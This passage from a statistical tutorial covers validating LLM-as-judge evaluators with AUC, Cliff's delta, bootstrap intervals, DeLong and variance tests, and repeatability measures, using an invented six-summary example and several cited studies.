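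This happens because items have different baselines, the levels around which a judge scores them whatever they are paired with. Some summaries are so polished, or some documents so vague, that almost any pairing looks acceptable. In this example, the baselines differ by far more than the one point that the right document adds.

When the judge is used to choose between summaries of the same document, the within-item result is the relevant one, because the summaries all share that document's baseline. When someone applies a single cut-off to summaries of many documents, differences in baseline matter, so the pooled AUC is more relevant. The judge in the four-item table would be excellent at the first task and poor at the second.

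With one mismatched score per item, the within-item comparisons on the diagonal make up only 1/*n* of the grid. For 100 items that is 1%, so the pooled AUC can stay high even if the judge gets every within-item comparison wrong. Cliff had separate statistics for paired data, one delta within subjects and one between them, according to RDocumentation's *Cliff_dependent*. In the running example, the within-item delta is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.667. The other 30 comparisons have 29 wins and a tie, for a delta of 0.967. Weighting these deltas by 6 and 30 gives the pooled delta of 0.917.

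"Within-item" is also ambiguous, because each mismatched pair belongs to two items. The diagonal keeps the summary and changes the document. The alternative is to keep the document and change the summary, for example by comparing document 1's own summary (score 9) with summary 6 on document 1 (score 5). When this is done for every document, the judge scores the matched pair higher in all six comparisons, even though the underlying scores are the same. Evaluators should report which one they held constant and choose it based on the intended use. For example, if the judge will be used to pick the best summary of a document, they should hold the document constant.

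In *Using Cliff's Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, Meissel and Yao (2024) recommend the pooled figure for most educational research, such as comparing a class before and after a course. They cite earlier findings that matched comparisons tend to produce larger effects, and warn that mixing the two kinds can mislead anyone who combines studies. Their advice suits research on how far a whole distribution has moved, but not the validation of a judge that has to choose between candidates.

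### How three recent papers handle items

*MQAScore* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an automated evaluator can tell which concepts fit a piece of music. The method asks a model that accepts audio a question, such as whether a clip belongs to a given genre, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gives a much finer scale than ratings from 1 to 5. For genre, the paper scores each of 1,000 clips against its true genre and nine wrong ones. For instruments, it uses 15,241 combinations of a clip, an instrument that is present and one that is absent. It reports both a pooled AUC, which compares all the right answers with all the wrong ones, and a "win rate", which is the fraction of comparisons within a clip that the right answer wins, averaged over clips.

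| Evaluator | Genre, pooled | Genre, within clip | Instrument, pooled | Instrument, within clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.915 | 0.887 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.893 | 0.849 |
| Music Flamingo | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.855 | 0.797 |
| CLAP | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.867 | 0.849 |
| MuQ-MuLan | 0.959 | 0.946 | 0.860 | 0.812 |

CLAP and MuQ-MuLan are older-style evaluators that measure how similar a text and a clip are. Lee and colleagues note that the pooled AUC penalizes an evaluator whose scores drift from clip to clip, as in the four-item table. That would make the pooled figure lower than the within-clip figure, but the within-clip figure is lower in nine of the ten comparisons, all except CLAP on genre. One likely reason is the pattern in summary 6. If a model mistakes a cello for a violin, it gives the right answer a low score and the wrong answer a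 high one on the same clip, so the losses are concentrated within clips. The win rate also gives no credit for ties and weights every clip equally, which may explain part of the difference.

Baselines have a much larger effect in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026). Two language models wrote up to ten programs for each programming problem, and the problem's tests determined which programs were correct. Campos and colleagues then compared several ways of predicting correctness without running the code. When a predictor learned from programs in one language and scored programs in another, its pooled AUC was between 0.67 and 0.81, but its AUC within problems was only 0.58 to 0.64.

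An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose nine of ten programs for an easy problem are correct, but only one of ten for a hard problem is. A predictor gives every program for the easy problem 0.8 and every program for the hard one 0.2. Comparing each correct program with each incorrect one gives 81 wins, 18 ties and 1 loss, so the pooled AUC is 0.90. Within each problem, every comparison is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, because the predictor separates the easy problem from the hard one but not correct programs from incorrect ones for the same problem.

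The two figures can rank methods in opposite orders. The simplest of the five methods asks the model whether the program is correct and reads off the probability of "Yes". For one of the models, Qwen3-Coder, this method had the lowest pooled AUC after the change of language (0.755) but the highest AUC within problems (0.629). Campos and colleagues conclude that such predictors are better for finding problems that need checking than for choosing between programs.

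A full derangement protects against this inflation because every document appears once in each set. A judge that looked only at the document would produce the same six scores in both sets, so its pooled AUC would be exactly 0.5. The protection weakens when failed runs remove pairs from one set, or when some documents get more mismatches than others. Keeping only the documents that have scores in both sets, and giving each of them the same total weight in each set, restores it. For example, if a document has three mismatched scores, each gets a weight of one third.

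With several mismatched scores per item, one can average per-item AUCs. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, did this for ten kinds of text, including summaries and translations. About 30 AI agents responded to each source, some faithfully and some with distortions or little effort. The evaluator compared two responses at a time and judged whether they came from the same source. A pair of faithful responses should score higher than a pair with one faithful and one problematic response, and the AUC measured how often it did. Averaging over sources gives each source equal weight, and baseline differences between sources can't affect the result.

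Their evaluator had an average AUC of about 0.73 over the ten kinds of text. A judge built on the same model but asked about quality had 0.66, even though it was given a reference text and its verdicts were averaged over many comparisons. On peer reviews, their evaluator had 0.544 and the quality judge had 0.483, which is slightly worse than chance. These values are much lower than the running example's AUC of 0.958, but the tasks aren't comparable because both responses in each of their pairs concern the same source, while the running example's mismatched summaries come from a different document.

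### From averages and spreads to AUC

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, AUC can be calculated from their averages and spreads. Psychologists who study perception use d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. When the two distributions have the same standard deviation σ, the difference between a random aligned score and a random mismatched one is also normal, with an average of d′ × σ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance that this difference is above zero is

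AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value.

Lin, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs*, compared this formula with a direct count. Their program scores whether photographs of a patient before and after surgery were taken under similar conditions. The 134 real pairs averaged 0.504 and 134 pairs of unrelated patients averaged 0.261, with standard deviations of 0.126 and 0.099. This makes d′ 2.15 and the predicted AUC 0.936, against a counted AUC of 0.928. Lin and colleagues present the formula as an equal-variance model, but their d′ uses the average of the two variances, so the formula requires normal scores but not equal spreads.

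In the running example, d′ is about 2.54 and the formula gives an AUC of 0.964, close to the counted 0.958. But judge scores are often far from normally distributed, with most aligned pairs at 8 or 9 and most mismatched pairs at 1. Counting is easy, so there is little reason to report only the predicted value. The formula is more useful for reading older studies that give averages and standard deviations but no AUC.

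### Why "large" says little here

Many papers call delta "negligible" below 0.147, "small" from there to 0.33, "medium" up to 0.474, and "large" beyond that. Romano and colleagues proposed these cut-offs in 2006 for data from student surveys. Torchiano's R package effsize applies the labels automatically, which has probably helped them spread.

The cut-offs for small, medium and large values of Cliff's delta derive from Cohen's d, which is computed like d′. Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He also expressed d as the percentage by which two normal curves fail to overlap, which is 14.7, 33.0 and 47.4 for these three values. Meissel and Yao explain that the cut-offs for delta, 0.147, 0.33 and 0.474, come from treating delta as the same percentage.

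That step is only approximate, because delta doesn't measure overlap. If every aligned pair scored 5 and the mismatched pairs split evenly between 1 and 9, the two sets would have no score in common and delta would be 0. For normal scores with equal spreads, the formula from the last section gives the exact conversion:

| Label begins at | Cohen's d | Delta (Romano and colleagues) | The same as AUC | Delta by the normal formula |
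|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.574 | 0.112 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.665 | 0.276 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.737 | 0.428 |

*Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, by Fiel Peres, lists a rival set of labels for A, which begin at 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71. Converted to delta, these thresholds are 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42, almost exactly the values in the last column. A delta of 0.45 is therefore "large" under this convention but "medium" under the other.

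Even researchers in the field that the labels came from have departed from Cohen's values. After a study of actual differences between 984 institutions, the National Survey of Student Engagement in the United States (NSSE, 2019) now uses "small" for a Cohen's d above 0.1, "medium" for one above 0.3 and "large" for one above 0.5. Differences between colleges are usually modest, so a d of 0.5 is large by comparison.

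When a judge is tested on gross mismatches, the adjustment should go in the opposite direction, because a judge can reach a "large" effect while making errors that nobody would accept from a human reader. "Large" begins at an AUC of 0.737. With six documents, a judge with 27 wins and 9 losses would qualify, even though it scored a summary of the wrong document higher in a quarter of the comparisons. AfterVibe's test-based grader also qualifies, with a delta of 0.486, but it passed about half of the programs written for a different task.

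Labels such as "large" fit better where the two groups could plausibly be close. *CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare ways of recovering from errors in engineering simulations. Letting a language model repair the failed script beat fixed repair rules with a delta of 0.81. The paper converts this into a probability of about 0.91 that a random run with model repair outscores a random run with fixed rules, though strictly the 0.91 includes half of any ties. That probability is more informative than the word "large", and it doesn't depend on a conventional cutoff.

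Meissel and Yao themselves call the labels rules of thumb and recommend comparing an effect with earlier results in the same field. For a judge, the natural comparisons are human readers, other judges and simple programs, all tested on the same pairs. An AUC of 0.958 looks less impressive when the human readers scored 1.0.

### What the order of the scores leaves out

Suppose a judge gives every aligned pair 5.1 and every mismatched pair 5.0. Every aligned pair scores higher than every mismatched pair, so AUC and delta are both 1. A judge that gives 10 and 1 gets the same values, because neither statistic depends on the size of the gap. d′ divides the gap by the spread, but it doesn't distinguish these judges either, because the spread within each set is zero and d′ becomes infinite for both.

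More generally, as Feng and Cliff note, delta stays the same under any transformation that preserves order. Halving or squaring all the scores doesn't change it. This is usually an advantage, since nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 on a judge's scale is as large as the step from 8 to 9. But it also means that AUC can't show whether a judge is calibrated, that is, whether an 8 means what its users think it means. A judge that scores everything three points too high has the same AUC as one that scores at the right level.

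Lee and colleagues added a second measure partly for this reason. For moods, vocals and uses of music, they replaced a concept with either the most distant alternative, such as a contradictory mood, or a near-synonym. They then divided the average change in score from the distant replacements by the average change from the near-synonyms. On vocals, Audio Flamingo Next and Music Flamingo had nearly the same AUC, 0.881 and 0.886, but ratios of 7.0 and 3.3. However, when the evaluators scored a whole caption with one concept replaced, near-synonyms hardly moved the score, which inflated some ratios to above 30 even as AUC fell.

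Another reason to report the averages alongside AUC is that a judge whose score is one part for the summary plus one part for the document must give the two sets equal averages, as shown earlier, but not necessarily an AUC of 0.5. For example, if the summary parts are 0, 0 and 3 and the document parts are 1, 1 and 4, the aligned scores are 1, 1 and 7. Moving each summary to the next document gives 1, 4 and 4. Both sets average 3, yet the AUC is 0.44. The discrepancy is usually smaller with many items, but an AUC slightly off 0.5 needn't mean that the judge responds to the pairing.

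AUC also combines every possible cut-off, whereas a user has to pick one. The judge that gives scores of 5.1 and 5.0 is useless to someone who accepts only summaries scoring at least 7, because they would reject every summary. Lin and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.928 for their photographs but deliberately gave no cut-off, because no surgeon had rated which pairs were acceptable.

Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), writing about medical tests, object that AUC does not account for how common a condition is or how serious each kind of error is. In the running example, flagging every summary that scores below 6 catches all six mismatched pairs and wrongly flags one of the six aligned ones. If the same rates held in an archive of 10,000 summaries, 100 of them filed under the wrong document, the judge would find all 100 but also flag 1,650 correctly filed ones. Fewer than 6% of its warnings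 would be right, although the AUC would still be 0.958. Whether that many false warnings is acceptable depends on how long it takes to check a warning and how much harm a misfiled summary does.

AUC no longer separates good judges when they win nearly every comparison. The three audio language models that Lee and colleagues tested were within 0.003 of one another on genre, but ranged from 0.855 to 0.915 on the harder task of recognizing instruments. The grid also contains no comparison between two aligned pairs. In the running example, the human readers gave summary 6 a 9, their joint highest score, while the judge gave it a 4, its lowest. The judge lost only 1.5 of its 36 points for that disagreement.

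## Putting intervals and tests on the separation

The AUC of 0.958 in the running example comes from six summaries, and another six could have given a quite different value. A significance test estimates how often a judge with no real separation would do this well by luck. An interval gives the range of true AUCs compatible with the data, which is usually more useful for validating a judge.

### Why a small p-value says little here

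A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The usual null hypothesis is that the judge can't tell matched from mismatched pairs, so its true AUC is 0.5. This is easy to reject, because even a program that counts shared words will score above 0.5 when the mismatched pairs are made from unrelated documents.

With enough items, even a tiny separation is statistically significant. For 1,000 matched and 1,000 mismatched scores, the Mann–Whitney test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level once the AUC exceeds about 0.525. A judge with that AUC could score the mismatched pair higher in 47% of comparisons.

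*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package that puts intervals and effect sizes first and keeps p-values partly because journals and researchers may expect them. A p-value is more informative if the null hypothesis sets a strong baseline, for example that the judge does no better than the word-counting program.

### What pairing does to the tests

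Three standard tests give very different answers on the six invented summaries:

| Test | What it uses | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney | The order of all 12 scores, treated as unrelated | 0.008 |
| Signed-rank | The six within-item differences, ranked by size | 0.06 |
| Sign | How many of the six differences are positive | 0.22 |

The Mann–Whitney U is 34.5. If the judge did not separate aligned from mismatched pairs, U would average 18 with a standard deviation of 6.2. The observed value is 2.7 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of 0.008 under the normal approximation. The other two tests use each summary's aligned score minus its mismatched score: 7, 5, 7, 3, 4 and −1. If plus and minus were equally likely, all 64 patterns of signs would be equally likely. At least five of the six signs agree in 14 of them, so the sign test's p-value is 0.22. The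 signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, and the one negative difference is the smallest in absolute value. Four of the 64 patterns are at least that lopsided, so its p-value is 0.06.

With six differences, neither paired test can give a p-value below 2/64, or about 0.03, even if all six differences favor the judge, which explains part of the gap.

The Mann–Whitney test also assumes 12 independent scores, but every summary and every document appears twice, once in each set. In this example, summaries with low aligned scores tend to have high mismatched ones (correlation −0.68), which makes the pooled p-value too small. It can also be too large. In the earlier four-item table, the aligned score was always exactly one point higher, yet an exact Mann–Whitney test gives a p-value of 0.69.

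Even the six differences are slightly dependent, since summary 1's difference involves documents 1 and 2 and summary 2's involves documents 2 and 3. If the judge gives higher scores to any summary paired with document 2, the first difference shrinks and the second grows. These effects cancel in the average but still add to the spread of the differences, so they tend to make the paired tests conservative.

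The right test therefore depends on how the pairs were built. If the aligned and mismatched pairs have no texts in common, the Mann–Whitney test is suitable, as is the Brunner–Munzel test, which allows unequal spreads. If each summary has a score in both sets, a paired test is better. Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for paired numeric scores and the sign test as the more conservative choice. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so the running example can illustrate the arithmetic but can't support conclusions.

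A paired test also needs correct pairing. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, constructed an example with 40 trials of two robot controllers. Matching the trials by their actual starting conditions gave p = 0.109, but matching them by trial number gave p = 0.00003. The same mismatch could happen with judges if one run drops a failed item and every later row moves up, so it's safer to match scores by the identity of the texts than by row number.

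### The bootstrap, item by item

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data at hand. For a judge with one aligned and one mismatched score per summary, it works like this:

1. Draw as many items as the data set contains, at random and with replacement, so some items come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take both scores of each drawn item, as many times as the item came up.
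3. Compute the AUC from these scores.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the AUCs as the ends of a 95% interval.

Suppose the first draw from the running example is 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6. The aligned scores are then 8, 8, 8, 6, 4, 4 and the mismatched scores are 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 5, which gives an AUC of 0.889. With very many draws, the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.00. The upper end is 1.00 because a third of the draws leave out summary 6, the only one that lowers the AUC below 1.00.

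The unit to resample is the largest group whose scores are likely to resemble each other. In the study of clinical photographs by Lin and colleagues, many of the 134 matched pairs came from the same publications and so shared cameras and lighting. Resampling single pairs would have made the interval too narrow, so each round drew 51 publications with replacement and rebuilt the matched and mismatched sets from them.

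A matched pair entered the sample once for each time its publication was drawn. Each mismatched pair combined photographs from two publications. It entered at most once, and only if both publications were drawn. After 5,000 rounds of resampling, the interval for the AUC of 0.928 was 0.896 to 0.959.

For summaries, the equivalent of a publication might be a news outlet, or an author who wrote several of the documents. The rule for mismatched pairs leaves fewer of them in each round, because the chance of two given publications both coming up is only about 40%. A typical round has about 54 mismatched pairs instead of 134, which probably widens the interval somewhat. One could instead multiply the two publications' counts, so that a pair enters twice if one came up twice and the other once, which keeps the average number of pairs close to 134.

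The interval also doesn't cover error from overfitting, which is possible because Lin and colleagues chose the weights in their score to maximize the separation between these same two sets. When they fitted the weights on some publications and tested on others, the AUC was 0.936, so overfitting had little effect.

Bootstrap intervals are unreliable in small samples. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on credit scoring, warns about AUC intervals when the smaller group has six or fewer cases or the scores include ties, and the running example has both problems. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals for averages and differences were too narrow in nearly every case, and Arawjo advises against them below 100 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small evaluations. The last two results are not specifically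 about AUC, but AUC intervals probably have the same problem.

### Comparing two judges on the same items

The most common way to compare the AUCs of two judges that scored the same pairs is DeLong's method, which starts from the grid of wins, ties and losses.

For each aligned score, the method computes the share of mismatched scores below it, counting ties as half. In the running example, these shares are 1 for the first five summaries and 0.75 for the sixth. For each mismatched score, the method computes the share of aligned scores above it, counting ties the same way. These shares are 1, 1, 1, 0.917, 1 and 0.833. Both lists average 0.958, which is the AUC. Dividing each list's variance by its length and adding the two results gives the variance *V* of the AUC. The standard error is the square root of *V*, which is 0.050 here.

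For two judges, the method builds the lists for each and also computes the covariance *C* between their AUCs. The test statistic is

z = (AUC₁ − AUC₂) / √(V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* explains that *C* matters because the same cases contribute to both AUCs, which makes the AUCs positively correlated. As an invented example, suppose the AUCs are 0.90 and 0.85, each with a standard error of 0.03. If the judges had scored separate sets of items, z would be 1.2 and p about 0.2. If they scored the same items and the AUCs had a correlation of 0.7, z would be 2.2 and p about 0.03.

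DeLong's method assumes that both scorers were fixed before the test and that the cases are a random, independent sample, according to *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*. Tuning a judge's prompt on the test items violates the first assumption. A derangement also breaks independence, because it uses every text twice. Summary 6, for example, lowers the scores in both lists, but the method treats the two drops as unrelated. Adding each item's two shares together before computing the variance corrects for most of this dependence and raises the standard error from 0.050 to 0.068.

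In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how badly dependence can distort the test. They compared equally good models by cross-validation, which trains and tests a model on several splits of the same data. DeLong's test should have had a false positive rate of about 5%, but the rate was 21% with one round of ten splits and 77% with 30 rounds. Rerunning a judge carries a similar risk. Thirty runs on 50 items produce 1,500 scores per set, but the scores from repeated runs on an item are not independent, so one should average the runs for each pair before testing.

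Bootstrapping the difference is often easier. *pROC*, a package for the statistical language R, redraws the cases 2,000 times, computes both AUCs each time, and divides the observed difference by the standard deviation of the redrawn differences. By default it samples the two classes separately, which would break the link between a summary's aligned and mismatched scores. Redrawing whole items is better when the mismatched pairs come from a derangement.

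A difference that isn't significant doesn't show that two judges are equally good, so parity needs its own test. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested for both difference and parity when they compared the accuracy of language-model judges with that of Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. One text could receive verdicts on several criteria, so they resampled whole texts 10,000 times. They called two judges different if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, and on a par if the 90% interval lay within 5 percentage points of zero. Of 27 comparisons, 8 showed a difference, 8 showed parity and 11 were inconclusive. Only 4 of the 8 differences remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

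### When the judge wins every comparison

The human readers in the running example have an AUC of exactly 1. Every bootstrap draw from their scores also gives 1, so the interval is a single point, and DeLong's variance is zero. Taken literally, these results would mean that the readers never make a mistake, but six summaries are too few to show that.

*What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* discusses this problem in a blood test for sepsis that ranked every patient above every control. Treating the 700 patient–control pairs as separate trials would give an interval from 0.995 to 1. The paper rejects that interval because the 700 pairs involve only 53 people. It reports a lower bound of 0.887 instead, based on the 25 comparisons one can make without using anyone twice.

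If the true chance of winning a comparison is *p*, the chance of winning *n* independent comparisons in a row is *pⁿ*. After *n* straight wins, the one-sided 95% lower bound on *p* is the value for which that chance is 5%, or 0.05^(1/*n*). The bound is 0.887 for 25 straight wins and 0.942 for 50, so a judge that wins all 50 may still lose about one comparison in 17. Raising the bound to 0.99 takes 299 straight wins.

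The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this to records with some losses. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) describes it as exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, which can fail in small samples. For five wins in six, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.996.

When each summary is paired with the next document, neighboring comparisons share a document, so only every second comparison can be counted as independent. The six invented documents therefore give three independent comparisons (summaries 1, 3 and 5), and the human readers' three wins give a lower bound of only 0.37. Fifty independent comparisons would require 100 documents when paired this way.

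The bound must also account for any search for a good prompt. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds* corrects its standard intervals for *m* candidate models by replacing the error rate α with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*). If a team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 independent pairs and reports one that wins all of them, the lower bound falls from 0.94 to 0.89.

### Using shuffled pairings as the baseline

Shuffling the summaries lets one measure the AUC that a judge with no real separation would have, rather than assume it is 0.5. This requires scoring every summary with every document, which takes 36 judgments for six items. The real AUC compares the six aligned scores with the other 30. One then shuffles the summaries, treats the new pairs as the aligned ones, and recomputes the AUC. The average AUC over several hundred shuffles is the baseline, and the real AUC minus this baseline is what the correct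 pairing adds.

Every shuffle uses each text as often as the real pairing does, so the method doesn't depend on the scores being independent. It also gives a p-value, which is the share of pairings, including the real one, whose AUC is at least as high as the real pairing's. But this p-value tests the same easy hypothesis as before, so the excess over the baseline is the number to report. The main drawback is that the method needs many judgments, 10,000 for 100 documents.

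Panossian (2026) registered this kind of control before collecting data for *Does the way we write a theory change the program*. Two language models each turned five psychological theories into small programs. If the theories determined the programs, two programs for the same theory should resemble each other more than programs for different theories. An AUC measured how often they did, and a "broken alignment" control subtracted the average AUC over 512 shuffles. The plan required the difference to be at least 0.20.

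The study combined two kinds of test with two ways of scaling the responses, which gave four cells. The excess was 0.020, 0.026, 0.026 and 0.00003, so the criterion failed in all four. The AUCs themselves were between 0.469 and 0.523.

The shuffled average was almost exactly 0.5 in three of the cells but 0.436 in the fourth. The fourth cell's AUC of 0.469 looks worse than chance but was slightly above its own baseline. Comparing an AUC with 0.5 can also make a judge look better than it is. For example, an AUC of 0.60 would be less impressive if shuffled pairings scored 0.56.

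### Why AUCs from different mixes don't compare

An AUC describes a judge on a particular set of pairs. Suppose that judge A has an AUC of 0.99 against unrelated documents and 0.75 against documents on the same topic, while judge B has 0.995 and 0.85. Judge B is better on both. If A's test contains 80% unrelated documents and B's only 20%, their overall AUCs are 0.94 and 0.88, and A looks better. (With the same aligned pairs throughout, the overall AUC is just the weighted average.)

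Testing both judges on the same pairs removes this problem, but the comparison can still depend on the mix of items. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) shows that a method can have the higher AUC within every group of items and still have the lower AUC on the mixture, because a pooled AUC also compares items from different groups.

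They construct a case with three groups. The first method separates positives from negatives perfectly within each group, but scores everything in one group higher than everything in the next. The second method has an AUC of 0.708 on any mixture of the groups. With equal groups, a third of the comparisons between a positive and a negative are within a group. The first method ranks all of those correctly, but only half of the rest, so its overall AUC is 0.667, lower than the second method's. It has the higher AUC on each group alone and on any mixture of two, so checking the groups separately or in pairs would have missed the reversal.

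To see whether this happens with real scores, Movahhedrad and colleagues took a language model's answers to 11,019 questions from four tasks and compared 35 methods for predicting which answers were wrong. One method won on all four tasks in 239 of the 595 comparisons between methods, but some mixture of the tasks reversed the order in 66 of those 239. Many reversals in the study depended on how answers were judged correct.

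Converting each method's scores to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals. For a judge, this would mean ranking news summaries only against other news summaries, and legal summaries only against other legal ones. The conversion can discard information, for example if the legal summaries really are worse. Reporting a separate AUC for each kind of mismatch and each kind of document avoids that loss and lets readers work out the result for a different mix of mismatches.

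## Testing the spread and repeatability of scores

A "variance test" of a judge can serve three purposes. It can check whether the aligned scores are more spread out than the mismatched ones, which requires a single run over both sets. It can check whether the judge repeats its scores on the same input, which requires several runs. It can also measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the items and how much from the runs, the prompt and the choice of judge, which requires several prompts and judges as well as several runs.

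### Comparing the spread of the two sets

In the running example, the aligned scores have a standard deviation of 1.79 and the mismatched scores 1.47. The usual way to test such a difference goes back to Howard Levene, who in 1960 turned the question about spread into one about averages. The more spread out a set is, the further its scores lie from its center on average. Levene measured distances from the mean. Brown and Forsythe switched to the median in 1974, and Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2009), in *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances*, cite simulation studies that favor the median version. It works like this:

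1. Find the median of each set, here 7.5 for the aligned scores and 2.5 for the mismatched ones.
2. Take each score's distance from its own set's median. The aligned distances are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the mismatched ones are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5.
3. Average the distances in each set, which gives 1.33 and 1.17.
4. Compare the two averages with an ordinary analysis of variance.

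For *k* sets with *N* scores in total, the last step computes

F = [Σ *n*ᵢ(*d̄*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*k* − 1)] / [ΣΣ(*d*ᵢⱼ − *d̄*ᵢ)² / (*N* − *k*)]

where *d*ᵢⱼ is a distance, *d̄*ᵢ the average distance in set *i*, *n*ᵢ the size of that set and *d̄* the overall average. Here F is 0.083/1.017, or about 0.08, on 1 and 10 degrees of freedom, and p is 0.78. Levene's original version gives an F of 0.10.

This doesn't show that the spreads are equal, because six items are too few to measure spread well. The difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if the average distances had differed by about 1.3 points, with the aligned average more than twice the mismatched one. If the scores were normal and independent, a 95% interval for the ratio of the two standard deviations would run from 0.45 to 3.2. Gastwirth and colleagues also say that the median version of the test rejects too rarely with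 ten or fewer scores per group. Even 14 per group may be too few. In class notes from the University of Vermont, the test gives a p-value of 0.43 for two groups of mice with standard deviations of 6.1 and 9.2.

The test also assumes that the two sets are independent, although each summary appears in both. The Pitman–Morgan test accounts for this pairing by correlating the sum of each summary's two scores with their difference. That correlation is zero when the spreads are equal. In the running example it is 0.26, which is far from significant.

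Aligned and mismatched scores can differ in spread for several reasons, so it helps to plot them before interpreting the difference. If aligned scores bunch at 9 and 10, the top of the scale may be too low to separate good summaries from very good ones. Mismatched scores may spread widely because some pairs use unrelated documents and score 1, while others use documents on the same topic and score 5. A wider spread in the aligned scores can also be a good sign, since only the aligned summaries should vary much in quality.

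### What unequal spread does to the Mann–Whitney test

The Mann–Whitney test calculates its p-value by assuming that the two sets come from the same distribution. But two sets can have a true AUC of 0.5 even when their distributions differ. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) notes that this happens when both distributions are symmetric around the same center but have different variances.

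Karch (2021), in *Psychologists should use Brunner-Munzel's instead of Mann-Whitney's U test*, simulated two normal populations with equal averages, one with four times the variance of the other, and made one sample twice as large as the other. The Mann-Whitney test rejected the null hypothesis about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and larger samples didn't fix this.

The error rate depends on the group sizes. For normal scores with this difference in variance, the large-sample rate is about 6% when the groups are the same size, as they are after a single derangement. It rises to about 11% if each summary has five mismatched scores and the aligned scores vary more.

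The Brunner–Munzel test avoids the problem by estimating the variability of each set separately. It divides the AUC's distance from 0.5 by the same standard error that DeLong's method uses. Karch recommends the test as the default and found it had about as much power as the Mann–Whitney test.

Karch advises using the permutation version, which gets the p-value by reshuffling the scores between the sets, when there are fewer than ten scores per group. The choice matters in the running example, where the statistic is 0.458/0.050, or 9.1, and the standard version gives a p-value of about 0.00001. With six scores in each set, no permutation test could give a p-value below 2/924, or 0.002. Like the Mann–Whitney test, the test itself is meant for independent samples, as the documentation of SciPy, a Python library, notes.

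### Running the judge again

The standard summary of repeated runs is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + noise variance)

Suppose the judge in the running example scores all 12 pairs a second time. These new scores are invented too.

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
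|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, first run | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Aligned, second run | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Mismatched, first run | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Mismatched, second run | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

With two runs, the noise variance is half the average squared difference between them. The item variance is the variance of the items' averages minus half the noise variance. The ICC then depends heavily on which pairs one includes:

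| Pairs included | Noise variance | Item variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, summaries 1 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| All aligned | 0.33 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| Aligned and mismatched | 0.25 | 6.82 | 0.96 |

The judge is about equally noisy in all three rows, but the ICC rises because the items differ more from one another. Rerunning a judge on a whole validation set will therefore give an inflated ICC simply because the set includes mismatched pairs. The ICC for the aligned pairs is more relevant to ordinary use, and it should be reported with the noise in points.

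The same effect may explain part of a result in *Rating Roulette* (2025), which ran judges three times on the same texts. On a set of summaries, two of the judges' repeated scores agreed well for coherence and consistency but poorly for fluency. Nearly all machine-written summaries are now fluent, so there are few real differences in fluency for the repeated scores to reflect.

The number of runs needed depends on their purpose. Three are enough for a rough ICC if there are many items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used 50 runs per question to study majority votes and found little gain beyond about 20.

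It's also worth checking that each rerun produces a new judgment. When Anand (2026) first repeated each judgment in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service between the researcher and the models returned a stored copy of the earlier answer 99.8% of the time. The judges looked perfectly consistent until the copies were discovered from the response identifiers.

### Repeatable scores and expert ratings

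Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, measured repeatability and agreement with experts on the same 18 Japanese-language counseling sessions. In each session, one AI system played the counselor and another played the client. The sessions paired each of three versions of the counselor with each of six client profiles. Four language-model evaluators scored every session three times on five qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen counseling experts also rated the sessions, and each session received eight to ten expert ratings.

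The table shows the overall score and "softening sustain talk", which is how well the counselor responds to a client's arguments against changing.

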